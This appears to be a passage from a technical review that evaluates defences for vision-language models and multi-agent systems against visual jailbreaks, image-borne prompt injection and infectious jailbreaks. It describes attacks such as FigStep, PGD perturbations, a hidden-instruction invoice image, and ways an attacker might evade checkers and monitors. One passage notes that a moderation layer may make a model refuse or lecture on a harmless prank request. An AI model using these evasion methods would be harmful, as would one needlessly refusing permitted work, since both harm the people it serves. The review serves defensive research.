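The model in training processes the attacked image, while the reference model processes the clean one. Suppose the reference model gives the refusal a log probability of −5 and the harmful answer −15, while the model in training gives them −12 and −8. Relative to the reference, the refusal's log probability has changed by −12 − (−5) = −7 and the harmful answer's by −8 − (−15) = 7. With β = 0.1, the input to σ is 0.1 × (−7 − 7) = −1.4, and the loss is −log σ(−1.4) = 1.62.

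If training brings the model's values under attack to −5 and −15, the loss is still 0.69. It falls to 0.13 if the values reach, for example, −3 and −33, which give 0.1 × (2 + 18) = 2. The loss therefore pushes the model to favour refusal more strongly under attack than the reference does without one.

Weng and colleagues compared this with direct adversarial training, which minimises $\log f_\theta(Y_r) - \log f_\theta(Y_p)$ on attacked images. They argue that the direct loss lets a model make both answers very unlikely, and that DPO's reference model prevents this. The formula does not support that explanation, because the reference's probabilities are constants and the DPO loss also stays the same if both answers become less likely by the same factor. A more plausible advantage is σ, which makes the DPO loss level off as $Y_p$ becomes more likely relative to $Y_r$, whereas the direct loss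 keeps falling without limit.

### Results against jailbreaks

The training set has 200 harmful image-text pairs based on HarmBench and 500 ordinary examples from LLaVA's instruction data. Of the harmful pairs, 80 come directly from HarmBench, 40 combine a text request with a blank image, and 80 use printed words or generated pictures. The refusal is always the same sentence, except in a variant where GPT-4o wrote refusals with explanations.

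In the two white-box tests, VisualAdv optimises one image for all 200 harmful requests, and MMPGDBlank optimises a separate image for each. The three black-box tests come from the MultiTrust benchmark. They use jailbreak scripts printed in images ("typographic"), samples from FigStep and MM-SafetyBench ("multimodal"), and text jailbreaks with a related picture ("cross-modal"). The table gives attack success rates (%) and MM-Vet scores for the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5:

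| Training | VisualAdv | MMPGDBlank | Typographic | Multimodal | Cross-modal | MM-Vet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.5 | 84.0 | 22.2 | 55.1 | 42.0 | 29.9 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 19.0 | 76.0 | 0.5 | 10.3 | 27.1 | 28.6 |
| Direct adversarial training | 20.0 | 17.5 | 3.5 | 24.1 | 28.4 | 28.9 |
| Ordinary DPO | 12.0 | 33.0 | 0.7 | 8.8 | 9.6 | 28.9 |
| DPO, robust reference only | 2.5 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.4 | 23.3 |
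| DPO, attacked images only | 7.5 | 8.5 | 0.5 | 3.4 | 9.1 | 28.9 |
| Adversary-aware DPO | 5.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 24.2 |
| Same, with reasoned refusals | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 2.0 | 3.2 | 29.2 |

Ordinary DPO already handles most black-box attacks, so training on attacked inputs matters most against the MMPGDBlank attack. The robust reference model accounts for nearly all of the extra protection and of the loss of usefulness. Refusals that give reasons recover almost all of that loss with little effect on safety. ESCO, a baseline that needs no training and turns unsafe images into text, kept LLaVA fully useful, but MMPGDBlank still succeeded 25% of the time.

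Weng and colleagues also tested four newer models. On InternVL2, MMPGDBlank's success rate fell from 65.5% to 33.5% with ordinary DPO and 9.0% with Adversary-aware DPO. On Qwen2.5-VL, it fell from 31.5% to 7.5% and 1.0%, respectively. Qwen2.5-VL's MM-Vet score dropped from 63.4 to 56.6, or to 61.6 with reasoned refusals. For LLaVA-1.5, each iteration of Adversary-aware DPO took 227 seconds, compared with 45 for ordinary DPO.

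### Perturbing hidden layers instead of pixels

In the cross-modal results, DPO on attacked images performed about the same as ordinary DPO (9.1% against 9.6%). In an earlier version, Weng and colleagues explained that pixel perturbations attack only the image channel, so training on them might not help against text jailbreaks. However, training the reference model also used only pixel perturbations, and it cut the rate to 2.4%. That model's low MM-Vet score suggests that it refuses more in general.

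To cover both channels, Weng and colleagues also tried latent adversarial training (LAT), which attacks the language model's hidden layers, where information from the image and the text mixes. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) describes a typical setup for text-only models. The attack takes 16 steps of PGD on the vectors at the embedding layer and layers 8, 16 and 24, and keeps the perturbation's ℓ2 size below 6. It makes the harmful answer more likely and the harmless one less likely, and the developer trains the model to do the reverse. In Adversary-aware DPO, the attack becomes

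$$\delta^* = \arg\max_{\delta \in \Delta} \log g_\theta(Y_r \mid h_\theta(x_I, x_T) + \delta)$$

where $h_\theta$ is the part of the model before the perturbed layer and $g_\theta$ is the part after it. Weng and colleagues perturbed layers 8, 16, 24 and 30.

The hidden-layer version protected less well against text jailbreaks than the pixel version. Jailbreaks succeeded 2.2% of the time on LLaVA-1.5, compared with 0.2% for the pixel version. On LLaVA-1.6, they succeeded 24.9% of the time, compared with 8.4% for the pixel version and 27.1% for ordinary DPO. The hidden-layer version also protected both models less well against MMPGDBlank. This agrees with Yin and colleagues' finding that LAT protected LLaVA slightly less well than training on real images.

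Weng and colleagues first suggested that hidden-layer training overfits to particular patterns, and later that hidden perturbations are less like what real attackers do, but they tested neither idea. The perturbations may have been too weak, since the hidden-layer version of LLaVA-1.6 was also more useful, scoring 42.6 on MM-Vet against 37.6. Without results for several perturbation sizes, the experiment shows only that this version of hidden-layer training did not help.

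### How new the test attacks were

AdPO was also tested on perturbations larger than the 2/255 used in training. At 8/255, LLaVA's COCO score was 42.5 with AdPO and 25.2 with FARE, and at 16/255 the scores were 20.2 and 8.2. Changing the attack algorithm made little difference. In the 2025 version of the paper, VQA-v2 accuracy was 32.4% under APGD, 33.1% under C&W and 32.8% under a smoother variant of C&W. The 2026 version also reports good robustness to CroPA and Verbose, two attacks designed for multimodal models.

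Targeted attacks are also absent from AdPO's training, which uses an untargeted attack. At 4/255, none of 100 attempts to make the model output one of five sentences succeeded against AdPO, compared with three against FARE. The sentences, such as one about an imminent earthquake, had little to do with most images. Liu and colleagues found that attacks succeed much more often when the target is close to the truth. One attack made the model call a frisbee a plate, and another made it describe people walking down a street as playing there. An attacker who needs only a small, believable error may therefore still succeed against AdPO.

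In jailbreak tests, LLaVA trained with AdPO complied with 8 of 40 harmful requests, both with a clean image and with a perturbation of 16/255. The original LLaVA complied with 14 and 25 respectively. The drop on clean images has no obvious explanation, since AdPO's training contains no refusals. Liu and colleagues warn that such tests may overestimate robustness. They did not test typographic attacks or adversarial patches.

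Several of the attacks used to test Adversary-aware DPO resemble its training data. The training set includes printed words, generated pictures and blank images attacked with PGD, which correspond to the typographic, multimodal and MMPGDBlank tests. This overlap weakens the comparison in which the trained LLaVA-1.5 resisted the black-box attacks better than GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. VisualAdv, in which a single image must work for every request, and the cross-modal text jailbreaks are better tests of generalisation.

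Weng and colleagues do not state the perturbation budget in training or testing, so it is unclear whether any attack used larger perturbations than those used in training. They also used MM-Vet to choose α, which may have slightly inflated the MM-Vet scores. Neither team designed an attack specifically to defeat its own defence. An attacker could target Adversary-aware DPO by optimising the image and a text suffix together, since its main version perturbs only the image.

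## Agentic Moderation: separate agents that check a model's answers

Most of the defences so far change a model's weights, so they require access to those weights. Multi-agent verification works outside the model, so a company can add it to a closed model that it uses through an online service. *Agentic Moderation* (Ren, Dras and Naseem, 2025) describes one such system, made up of four agents with different jobs. According to the abstract, it reduces attack success by 7–19%, but the results in the paper's tables are much less favourable.

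### One harmful request, step by step

The worked example is a FigStep attack. The image shows the heading "List of tools for generating fake business transactions" above three empty numbered items, and the typed prompt is a request for about 100 words on each item. Without the agents, the model describes a generator of fake transactions, a generator of fake credit cards and a fake payment gateway.

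The **Shield** receives the image and the text first. It sorts the request into one or more of 45 categories, each with an action (block, reframe or forward) and rules about what the answer should and should not contain. Here it chooses "fraud, scams, deception", whose action is to reframe. The rules permit general education about scams and forbid phishing emails and scam scripts. The Shield adds all this to the prompt.

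The **Responder** is the multimodal model being protected. It answers the extended prompt. *SHIELD* (Ren, Dras and Naseem, 2025), the earlier paper that introduced the Shield, describes even "block" as only an instruction to refuse, so the protection depends on the model following instructions. In the example, the Responder recommends software that produces realistic invoices and purchase orders, and adds that people should use it lawfully.

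The **Evaluator** receives the request, the answer and sometimes a written description of the image. It labels the request as safe or harmful, and the answer as a refusal, a completion or "non-following" (the model neither refused nor did the task). It also scores how well a completion answers the request.

The **Reflector** receives the typed request, the Shield's rules and the answer, but not the image. It returns either "Safe" or a problem with a suggested fix. If it finds a problem, the Responder tries again, at most twice. In the example, the Reflector flags the fake credit cards and payment gateways. The new answer lists a payment simulator, a generator of mock customer data and templates for invoices and purchase orders.

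This answer is milder, though invoice templates could still help someone fake a transaction. The Reflector's objection doesn't match the Shield's answer, which mentions neither credit cards nor payment gateways. The undefended answer mentions both, so the example probably shows the Reflector working alone.

### A harmless request that looks suspicious

In another example, a user wants to convince a friend to put a screen protector on backwards. This looks like a harmless prank, but the Shield again classifies the request as "fraud, scams, deception". The Responder would therefore get the same rules about phishing and scam scripts, and might lecture the user about fraud or refuse.

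Ren and colleagues do not report whether their system corrects needless refusals, and its design has no obvious way to do so. The Reflector's prompt covers only harmful content, and a refusal contains none. The Evaluator could label the request safe and the answer a refusal, but no step uses that combination to request a better answer.

Agentic Moderation tested usefulness on MMBench, a set of ordinary questions about images. With both the Shield and the Reflector, accuracy rose from 80% to 82% for LLaVA-1.5 but fell from 74% to 68% for LLaMA 3.2 Vision. The paper did not test harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, and neither did SafeMLLM.

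### Results on five datasets

The experiments use 100 requests from each of five datasets. Besides FigStep and MM-SafetyBench, these are AdvBench, flowcharts that contain harmful instructions, and SIUO, in which the text and the image are each harmless but together call for an unsafe answer. The table gives averages over the five datasets (%):

| Model | Attack success, no agents | Shield only | Reflector only | Both | Non-following, no agents | Non-following, both | Refusals, no agents | Refusals, both |
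|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 68 | 54 | 55 | 53 | 17 | 17 | 15 | 30 |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 71 | 66 | 65 | 63 | 9 | 9 | 20 | 28 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 63 | 64 | 62 | 63 | 12 | 5 | 25 | 33 |
| LLaMA 3.2 Vision | 6 | 26 | 26 | 23 | 73 | 39 | 21 | 38 |

Ren and colleagues report changes in percentage points. LLaVA-1.5's attack success rate, for example, falls from 68% to 53%, which is 15 points, or 22% of the original rate. The abstract's range of 7–19% does not match the table. In the table, attack success falls by 15 and 8 points for the two LLaVA models, stays the same for Qwen and rises by 17 points for LLaMA. The average over the four models falls from 52% to 50.5%. The 19% figure may come from *SHIELD*, in which the Shield alone lowered LLaVA-1.6's rate from 71% to 52%.

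The claim about refusals is better supported. The abstract gives an increase of 4–20%, and the table shows increases of 8 to 17 points. Non-following was stable only for the LLaVA models.

*Seeing the Threat* (Ren, Dras and Naseem, 2025) offers a plausible explanation for LLaMA's result. When given an image of printed words, the model often replied that it could not provide anyone's identity, even though the image showed no person. Such replies count as non-following, so its attack success rate was low partly because it misunderstood the task. With the Shield's added instructions, LLaMA refused more requests and also complied with more, apparently because the instructions made it engage with them.

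The results by dataset show where the agents helped. Each cell gives the attack success rate (%) without agents and then with both:

| Dataset | LLaVA-1.5 | LLaVA-1.6 | Qwen2.5-VL | LLaMA 3.2 Vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 37 → 2 | 21 → 3 | 1 → 4 | 3 → 30 |
| FigStep | 66 → 80 | 74 → 80 | 78 → 71 | 13 → 38 |
| MM-SafetyBench | 69 → 44 | 81 → 53 | 60 → 56 | 7 → 17 |
| SIUO | 87 → 82 | 86 → 84 | 78 → 87 | 6 → 22 |
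| Flowcharts | 86 → 62 | 96 → 98 | 99 → 100 | 1 → 8 |

With the agents added, FigStep, the attack in the worked example, succeeded more often against three of the four models. The LLaVA models improved most clearly on MM-SafetyBench. Their gains on AdvBench are doubtful. The rates of attack success, non-following and refusal should add up to 100%, but LLaVA-1.5's baseline rates are 37%, 2% and 95%. If the refusal rate is correct, at most 5% of attacks can have succeeded without the agents, and most of the reported improvement disappears.

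The detailed categories may not matter much either. In *SHIELD*, Ren and colleagues also gave LLaVA-1.5 the same general safety rule for every request. This lowered attack success from 68% to 54%, slightly below the 56% with the full Shield.

### What the extra calls cost

An undefended model needs one call to answer a request, but adding the Shield and the Reflector raises this to at least three, and a rewrite adds more. Ren and colleagues measured an average of 9.5 seconds for the answer, 1.54 seconds for the Reflector and 0.015 seconds for the Shield, so the two agents together would add 16% to the response time.

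The Shield's reported time is hard to reconcile with *SHIELD*, where classifying one request took 2.65 seconds with GPT-5-mini and 1.23 seconds with a cheaper model. The Shield's time may cover only looking up the rules, or reusing stored classifications. If the Shield takes as long as *SHIELD* reports, the agents add between 2.8 and 4.2 seconds, or 29% to 44%. Every 1,000 classifications cost only a few cents.

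A rewritten answer should take about as long to generate as the first one. The Reflector's average time is far below 9.5 seconds, so either rewrites were rare or the measurement excludes them.

### When a second checker helps

If two checkers examine each request and either can stop it, an attack gets through only when both miss it. If each misses 20% of attacks and their errors are independent, both miss 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. If they fail on the same inputs, both miss 20%, and the second checker adds no protection.

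Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula for the cases in between:

$$P(\text{both miss}) = p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}\sqrt{p_2(1-p_2)}$$

$p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two miss rates, and ρ is the correlation between the errors. If both miss rates are 20%, the result is 0.04 + 0.16ρ, which is 9.8% at a correlation of 0.36 and 8.2% at a correlation of 0.26.

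Gorbett and colleagues measured average correlations for pairs of models from the same family and from different families on the task of judging whether statements were true. With one type of classifier that reads a model's internal activations, mixing families reduced the share of false statements that both models accepted only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

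A second agent's accuracy can matter more than its independence from the first. Suppose the first agent misses 20% of attacks. If the second misses 40%, with fully independent errors, 0.2 × 0.4 = 8% of attacks get past both. If the second misses 20%, and its errors have a correlation of 0.2 with the first agent's, 7.2% get past both.

Adding more checkers brings quickly diminishing returns. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate to each other. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced less than one such case. With an average correlation of 0.391, the panel was worth

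$$\frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} \approx 2.2$$

independent votes. Its majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model, and on a second dataset the best model beat the panel by 6.5 points.

The Shield and the Reflector also seem to fail against many of the same attacks. On LLaVA-1.5, attack success was 68% with neither agent, 54% with the Shield and 55% with the Reflector. If their effects were independent, using both would lower it to about 44% (68% × 54/68 × 55/68), but the measured rate was 53%. The comparison is rough because neither agent simply blocks requests. Both give instructions to the same Responder, so an attack that makes the Responder ignore instructions can defeat both.

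Using one base model for several agents creates a similar risk. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that a model acting as judge accepts a wrong answer when it would have given the same one. Extra agents can still help when they examine a request differently. *CourtGuard* (2026) reports that systems in which several agents debate a request caught over 90% of attacks that used Puzzler, a text jailbreak, while ordinary single judges caught less than half.

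A second checker can also add false alarms. If each checker wrongly stops 5% of harmless requests, the pair stops 5% when their mistakes coincide and 9.75% when they are independent. Checkers that make independent mistakes catch more attacks, but they also stop more harmless requests.

### Agents that share a vision encoder

For attacks with hidden noise, what matters most is whether the agents use the same vision encoder. In transfer tests, Malik and colleagues found that the encoder matters much more than the language model. A retrained version of the same encoder may not be different enough. Images perturbed at 8/255 to attack LLaVA with FARE-4 also cut the caption score of LLaVA with the original CLIP from 126.5 to 44.9.

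A separate encoder makes attacks harder but not impossible, because an attacker can optimise one image against several encoders at once. It does little against FigStep, because any good encoder can read its printed words.

In Agentic Moderation, the Shield can use a different model from the Responder, and the Reflector avoids the encoder problem by working only with text. But without the image, the Reflector cannot tell whether the answer describes it correctly. If noise makes the Responder call a dog a fire hydrant, the Reflector will find nothing harmful in the answer.

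### Checking for false descriptions

VALD addresses this problem by comparing several descriptions of the same image. Kadvil, Fares and Tal (2026), in *VALD*, also reduce the cost by saving the expensive checks for suspicious images:

1. The system makes ten copies of the image with crops, masked pixels, blur or JPEG compression, and the vision encoder processes them all. These changes disrupt hidden noise, so the copies of an attacked image usually get quite different embeddings. If the embeddings stay similar, the model answers as usual.
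2. Otherwise, the model describes the original and every copy. If the descriptions agree, the system keeps the original answer.
3. If they disagree, a larger language model reads the descriptions, without the image, and combines the details that recur.

An answer took 1.8 seconds without the defence, 1.9 seconds if the image passed the first check, and 22.9 seconds if it went through every stage. About 95% of clean images pass the first check, so clean images take at most 0.95 × 1.9 + 0.05 × 22.9 ≈ 3 seconds on average. An attacked image that goes through every stage takes almost 13 times as long as an undefended answer, which an attacker could exploit to slow down the service.

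Kadvil and colleagues measured how similar LLaVA's captions were to human ones, with 1 as the highest score. Under MF-ii, an attack that uses the vision encoder's weights, LLaVA scored 0.268 without a defence, 0.570 with FARE and 0.716 with VALD, which is close to its 0.722 on clean images.

Shared errors limit this method too. M-Attack computes its perturbation on cropped images, so the attack survives cropping. VALD scored 0.359 with crops alone, no better than the undefended model's 0.360, and 0.673 with the full mix of changes. In another case, noise in a picture of two motorcycles made most copies appear to show a third, and the final caption included all three.

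*PDA* (2026) leaves the image unchanged but rewords the question, splits it into smaller ones and combines the answers. Every answer still depends on the same attacked image, so a perturbation that consistently changes what the image seems to show could mislead most of them.

### Protection without changing the weights

Because Agentic Moderation leaves the model's weights unchanged, an operator can update the Shield's rules immediately, or use different rules for children and adults. But the Responder is as easy to attack as before, and anyone who can use it without the agents avoids the protection.

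Prompts can also be a much weaker defence than training. FigStep succeeded against LLaVA-1.5 in 80% of cases with both agents, while Zong and colleagues reduced its success rate to zero by fine-tuning on VLGuard. The tests used different samples and judges, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap. An external checker would be stronger if it could block a request or an answer itself. *Verifying Intent and Harm* (2026) describes such a system for text, in which several agents examine the prompt and answer together and can block delivery.

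### Attackers who know about the checkers

Ren and colleagues tested only requests from existing benchmarks. An attacker who knew about the agents could word a request so that the Shield reframes it instead of blocking it, or put text in the image that makes the request look like a lesson in fraud prevention. Kadvil and colleagues did not test an attack against all of VALD's image changes at once. An attacker might be able to use expectation over transformation, which Malik and colleagues used against random noise, to make every changed copy of an image produce the same false description.

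Research on model judges often doesn't test attackers who know the defence. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025), a broad study of the judges' robustness, leaves such attackers to future work. *CourtGuard* lists "Adaptive Attacks" among its tests, but that is the name of an existing jailbreak method, not an attack designed against CourtGuard.

Attackers can also target the checker. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (2026) describes perturbed images that make a multimodal guard model flag harmless requests, so that the service stops working for its users.

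*Securing Multimodal AI through Internal Information Decomposition* (2026) tests a detector against an informed attacker, though the detector is a single system rather than separate agents. It measures how the image and the text influence a model's first output token. The attacker tried to produce harmful answers while keeping these measurements close to those of harmless requests. Under the strictest setting, the detector did no better than chance, but only 6.8% of attacks produced harmful answers. The attacker optimised a substitute for the detector's score, so an attack on the score itself might do better.

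## Provenance checks and attacks that spread between agents

The checkers in Agentic Moderation and VALD examine what one model is about to tell a user. In many newer systems, several agents exchange messages and use tools such as email, so a poisoned image can cause harm before anyone reads an answer. One agent describes the image, another receives the description as an ordinary internal message, and a third acts on it with no record that the instruction came from an image from an outside source. A provenance check records where content came from and how far the system should trust it. *LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) found that defences for single prompts were well established, but work on risks between agents was largely exploratory.

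### Following one instruction through the checks

*Toward Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Abdel Moaty and Almutairi, 2025) proposes a framework for systems built with LangChain, a software library that connects language models to tools and to one another. The framework surrounds the main task model with a text sanitiser, a visual sanitiser and an output validator, which share a ledger of trust scores.

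Suppose a supplier emails a picture of an invoice with small print instructing the assistant to forward all invoices to another address. The text sanitiser splits the email's text into short spans, and a classifier estimates whether each span tries to override the system's instructions. The text is harmless, so it passes. The visual sanitiser uses text-recognition software to read the words in the picture. It also inspects the file's metadata and computes a CLIP embedding for each image patch, which an anomaly detector checks for hidden content. The sanitiser uses these signals to give each patch a trust score and blurs the patches that score low. If this works, the small print is unreadable before the main model receives the invoice.

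Both sanitisers record their scores and the content's source in the ledger. Whenever an agent assembles a prompt for the main model, another sanitising step looks up the scores and weakens or removes low-trust passages. The small print therefore does not become trustworthy when an agent copies it into a message. The main model then uses an attention mask to limit the influence of low-trust content on its output.

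The output validator checks for broken rules and leaked secrets, and estimates how much low-trust content contributed to the output. If that contribution is large, the main model generates the output again under a stricter mask. The email tool runs only if the validator approves the output.

Most of these steps depend on the initial trust score, which comes from the detectors and not simply from the content's source. If the visual sanitiser mistakes the small print for a normal payment term, the ledger records it as trustworthy. The later sanitising step then leaves it unchanged, and the validator finds no low-trust influence. Only the validator's general rules might stop the email. The checks therefore share errors, as the agents in Agentic Moderation seemed to.

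One version of the prototype uses GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's online service, which does not let customers set an attention mask or read the model's attention patterns. Syed and colleagues do not explain how they apply the mask or measure influence in that version.

### What the 94% detection figure shows

Syed and colleagues report that their framework detects 94% of injections, compared with 66% for safety fine-tuning, 61% for output filtering and 52% for keyword filtering. "Trust leakage", their measure of how much low-trust content influences the output, fell from 0.24 to 0.07. Accuracy on harmless tasks was 96%, compared with 94% for a single multimodal model.

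These numbers are weak evidence because the paper does not name a dataset or report the number of test cases or the false-alarm rate. It also calls the 94% both a detection rate and an accuracy, which are different measures. In a test with 100 attacks and 100 harmless inputs, 94% accuracy could mean 12 missed attacks and no false alarms, or no missed attacks and 12 false alarms. The accuracy on harmless tasks suggests that false alarms were not a severe problem, but it is two points higher than the unfiltered model's, and a filter that only removes content has no obvious way to produce that gain. The gain may be due to chance or a difference in set-up.

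The keyword filter's 52% also depends on how many of the attacks were in images, because a filter that checks only text will miss every instruction in an image. Syed and colleagues did not remove parts of the framework to find out which ones help, or test it against an attacker who knew about it. They list "Multimodal Provable Safety" among its properties but give no proof.

Dai, Ying and colleagues (2026) tested a related idea for text much more thoroughly in *SafeFlow*. Their system attaches risk labels to a request, carries them along as agents divide up the work, and checks the whole chain before any irreversible action. Across four benchmarks, it cut the average attack success rate from 69.3% to 12.7%. It wrongly blocked 4.6% to 7.2% of harmless tasks, depending on the benchmark, and added about nine seconds to each harmful workflow. When Dai and colleagues rewrote the requests with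 four known jailbreak methods, attack success rose to between 19% and 32%. Comparable tests of the multimodal framework would probably also show a less favourable result than 94%.

### Trusting content by its origin

An alternative is to distrust all content from outside, whether or not it looks suspicious. In *Agentic AI Defense*, Yocam, Vaidyan and colleagues (2026) apply this approach to instructions hidden in images. They point out that existing provenance systems label the text that tools return, so they can miss an instruction that becomes text only when a tool extracts it from an image.

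In this system, a layer of software between the agents and their tools labels everything extracted from an image as untrusted. The layer keeps its own record of which agents have received that content, directly or through messages. If one of those agents then tries to send an email or make a payment, the layer blocks the action. In the invoice example, the assistant would be unable to forward anything even if it read the small print.

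All 24 test attacks succeeded without a defence, 15 succeeded against each of two text scanners, and none succeeded against this system. The last result follows almost directly from the system's rule, which ignores the wording that the attacks varied, so the test mostly confirms that the software applies the rule correctly. A simpler tracker also stopped all 24 attacks, but it relied on labels that the agents presented. A compromised agent could attach a genuine "trusted" label from an unrelated tool, and the layer's own record would expose this.

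The rule also blocks legitimate work. One of three harmless tasks failed because it involved paying an invoice whose number came from an image. An override that requires approval and leaves a record fixed this. The system also fails if the operator forgets to register an extraction tool. A similar problem arises when a multimodal model reads the image itself, because the layer has no separate tool output to label. To be safe, the operator would have to treat the model as exposed after every outside image, so many more ordinary actions would need approval.

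Signed messages are another way to establish origin. Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, tested them in a text-only system of six agents, where each message carried a cryptographic signature and a list of earlier contributors. Injection through messages between agents fell from 31% to 2.8%. However, a signature only identifies the sender. An agent that has been fooled into obeying instructions in the small print of an invoice will still sign its next message. Paul and Nandy also used a classifier to check messages for instructions, which raised false alarms in 2.3% of cases.

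*Render Before Reading* (2026) takes the separation of channels further. It proposes turning untrusted text into an image before the model reads it, while trusted instructions stay as text. The reasoning is that models learn to follow instructions almost entirely from text, so they should be less likely to follow instructions in an image. FigStep exploits the same gap in training, so the gap may help against injection while making jailbreaks easier.

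### How a jailbreak spreads

In an infectious jailbreak, a manipulated image makes an agent misbehave and pass the image to others, so the attacker needs to reach only one agent. *Agent Smith* (Gu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) simulated this with up to a million LLaVA-1.5 agents. Each agent kept a small album of images and a record of recent chats. In every round, half of the agents each chose an image from their album, sent it to a random partner and asked a question about it. The partner answered and added the image to its own album.

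If $c_t$ is the share of agents that carry the harmful image in round t, the next round's share is

$$c_{t+1} = c_t + \frac{\beta}{2}\,c_t(1-c_t) - \gamma c_t$$

Here β is the chance that a carrier infects a healthy partner when it asks the question, and γ is the chance that a carrier loses the image in a given round. The division by two is there because a carrier asks questions in, on average, only half of the rounds.

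Suppose 10% of agents are carriers and β is 0.8. New infections add 0.4 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 3.6 percentage points. If γ is 0.1, recovery removes one point, so the share grows to 12.6% and eventually levels off at 75%. If γ is 0.4, recovery removes four points and the outbreak shrinks. The infection dies out if β is no more than twice γ, so a defence can work by slowing the spread or speeding up recovery.

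Without a defence, nearly all of the million agents were infected after 27 to 31 rounds. Under ideal conditions for the attacker, reaching a billion would take only about 14 more rounds.

### Testing an agent in private conversations

Ma, Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Catching the Infection Before It Spreads*, try to remove the image before an agent can pass it on. In their method, Foresight-Guided Local Purification (FLP), each agent privately simulates conversations between personas with different names and personalities. A healthy agent's choice of images and answers should vary with the persona, while an infected agent tends to return to the same image and give similar answers.

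FLP measures the variety of images by their entropy:

$$E = -\sum_I P(I)\log P(I)$$

$P(I)$ is the share of simulated conversations in which the agent chose image I. With four conversations and four different images, the entropy is log 4 ≈ 1.39. It falls to 0.56 if three of the four conversations use the same image, and to zero if all four do. FLP also calculates how different the conversations are, as 1 minus the average cosine similarity of their embeddings. It treats an agent as infected only if both the entropy and this difference are below thresholds set using healthy agents.

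With the default four personas, the paper's formula gives only two conversations to compare. A healthy agent choosing at random from ten images would pick the same one twice 10% of the time, so a second measure helps. Entropy alone falsely flagged 12.3% of healthy agents, compared with 6.8% for both measures together. Varying the personas matters even more, as FLP found 95% of infected agents when the personas differed but only 23% when they were identical.

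Once FLP flags an agent, it compares the simulated conversations with those from the previous round. A sudden change suggests that the harmful image has just arrived, so FLP deletes the newest image and chat record. Otherwise, it divides the album in half, tests each half and keeps dividing any part that still looks infected. When a suspicious part has three images or fewer, FLP deletes all of them. This takes few tests but usually deletes some harmless images. In an experiment with 1,000 agents, FLP removed 97.7% of harmful images and kept 80.6% of harmless ones.

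### FLP compared with a spreading cure

*Cowpox* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the main comparison, uses the spread of images between agents as a defence. A few guard agents inspect answers for signs of infection and create a "cure" image, which other agents choose over the harmful one and pass on in the same way. In the paper's tests, with guards making up about 3% of the agents, over 95% of infected agents recovered, but only after about 90% of all agents had been infected at some point.

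Ma and colleagues tested both defences with 128 LLaVA-1.5 agents, four of them infected at the start, over 64 rounds. These are their results for an image perturbation of 16/255:

| Measure | No defence | Cowpox | FLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents infected at any time (%) | 100 | 94.5 | 0 |
| Most agents infected at once (%) | 100 | 40.6 | 0 |
| Variety of chosen images, as % of a healthy system | 27.2 | 42.1 | 100 |
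| Average spread of meanings in the chats (healthy system: 0.51) | 0.23 | 0.54 | 0.56 |

In the worst of the eight attack settings, seven of the 128 agents (5.47%) became infected with FLP in use. FLP took about twice as long to run as the single-persona version.

Ma and colleagues argue that Cowpox makes agents' answers alike and suppresses the symptoms without restoring the agents. Their results support part of this. Under Cowpox, agents keep choosing the same few images, and their topics move away from those of a healthy system. But their chats are about as varied in meaning as a healthy system's, so the sameness is more in the images than in the answers. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that Cowpox, their cure, can make conversations monotonous and cannot fully recover lost information.

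The zeros for FLP depend on the favourable assumption that the infected agents run it too. In most settings, these agents clean their own albums before the first exchange, so the image never spreads. An attacker who hosts one of the agents, a case that Wu and colleagues consider, could switch the defence off and keep sending the image. The other agents would then have to catch it each time it arrived.

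False alarms also matter because they can outnumber correct detections when few agents are infected. In a detection test with 800 agents, FLP wrongly flagged 5.7% to 7.1% of healthy ones. Ma and colleagues say that 70% of the agents carried harmful images, but their precision and accuracy figures fit a share of 30%. With four infected agents among 128, a false-alarm rate of 6.5% would mean about eight false alarms and at most four correct ones. Each healthy agent that FLP wrongly flagged would lose at least one image.

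FLP also prevented infection in three other models, but the evidence for these is weaker. InternVL2 and InstructBLIP have the same infection rates to two decimals, both with no defence and with Cowpox, which suggests a copying error. On InternVL2, the variety of chosen images under FLP also fell to 54% of the healthy level by the last round.

Neither paper establishes what a well-informed attacker could do. Wu and colleagues tested an attacker who used the cure to build a stronger harmful image, and a smaller outbreak followed. Ma and colleagues argue that FLP is harder to evade because an infectious image needs the repetitive behaviour that FLP detects, but they did not test this. Since FLP requires both measures to be low, an attacker might evade it by keeping just one normal, though the image might then spread more slowly.

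### Communication as protection and as risk

Agents must communicate to check one another, but each message can also carry an attack. Cowpox sends its cure along the same route as the infection. FLP avoids that route by having each agent examine itself, so no independent agent confirms the diagnosis.

How agents divide their work can matter as much as how much they communicate. In *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*, Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026) gave harmful browser tasks to GPT-4o in several arrangements. A single agent completed 10% of them. A coordinator with two specialised helpers completed 38%, because it split harmful goals into harmless-looking steps for the helpers. When one helper instead reported back to the coordinator after every step, the system completed only 3% and was at least as accurate as the single agent on ordinary tasks. The harmful tasks came from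 a malicious user rather than a poisoned image, but the result suggests that a checker needs access to the overall goal as well as the latest message.

Stronger monitoring usually reduces a system's efficiency and task performance because it restricts cooperation between agents. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) calls this loss the "multi-agent security tax".

### What checks and robust encoders each miss

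Provenance checks can stop an instruction printed visibly in an image, which an encoder such as FARE learns to preserve. The checks can also stop instructions in text, metadata or another agent's message, which never pass through the image encoder. If a check depends only on where an instruction came from, rewording it doesn't help the attacker.

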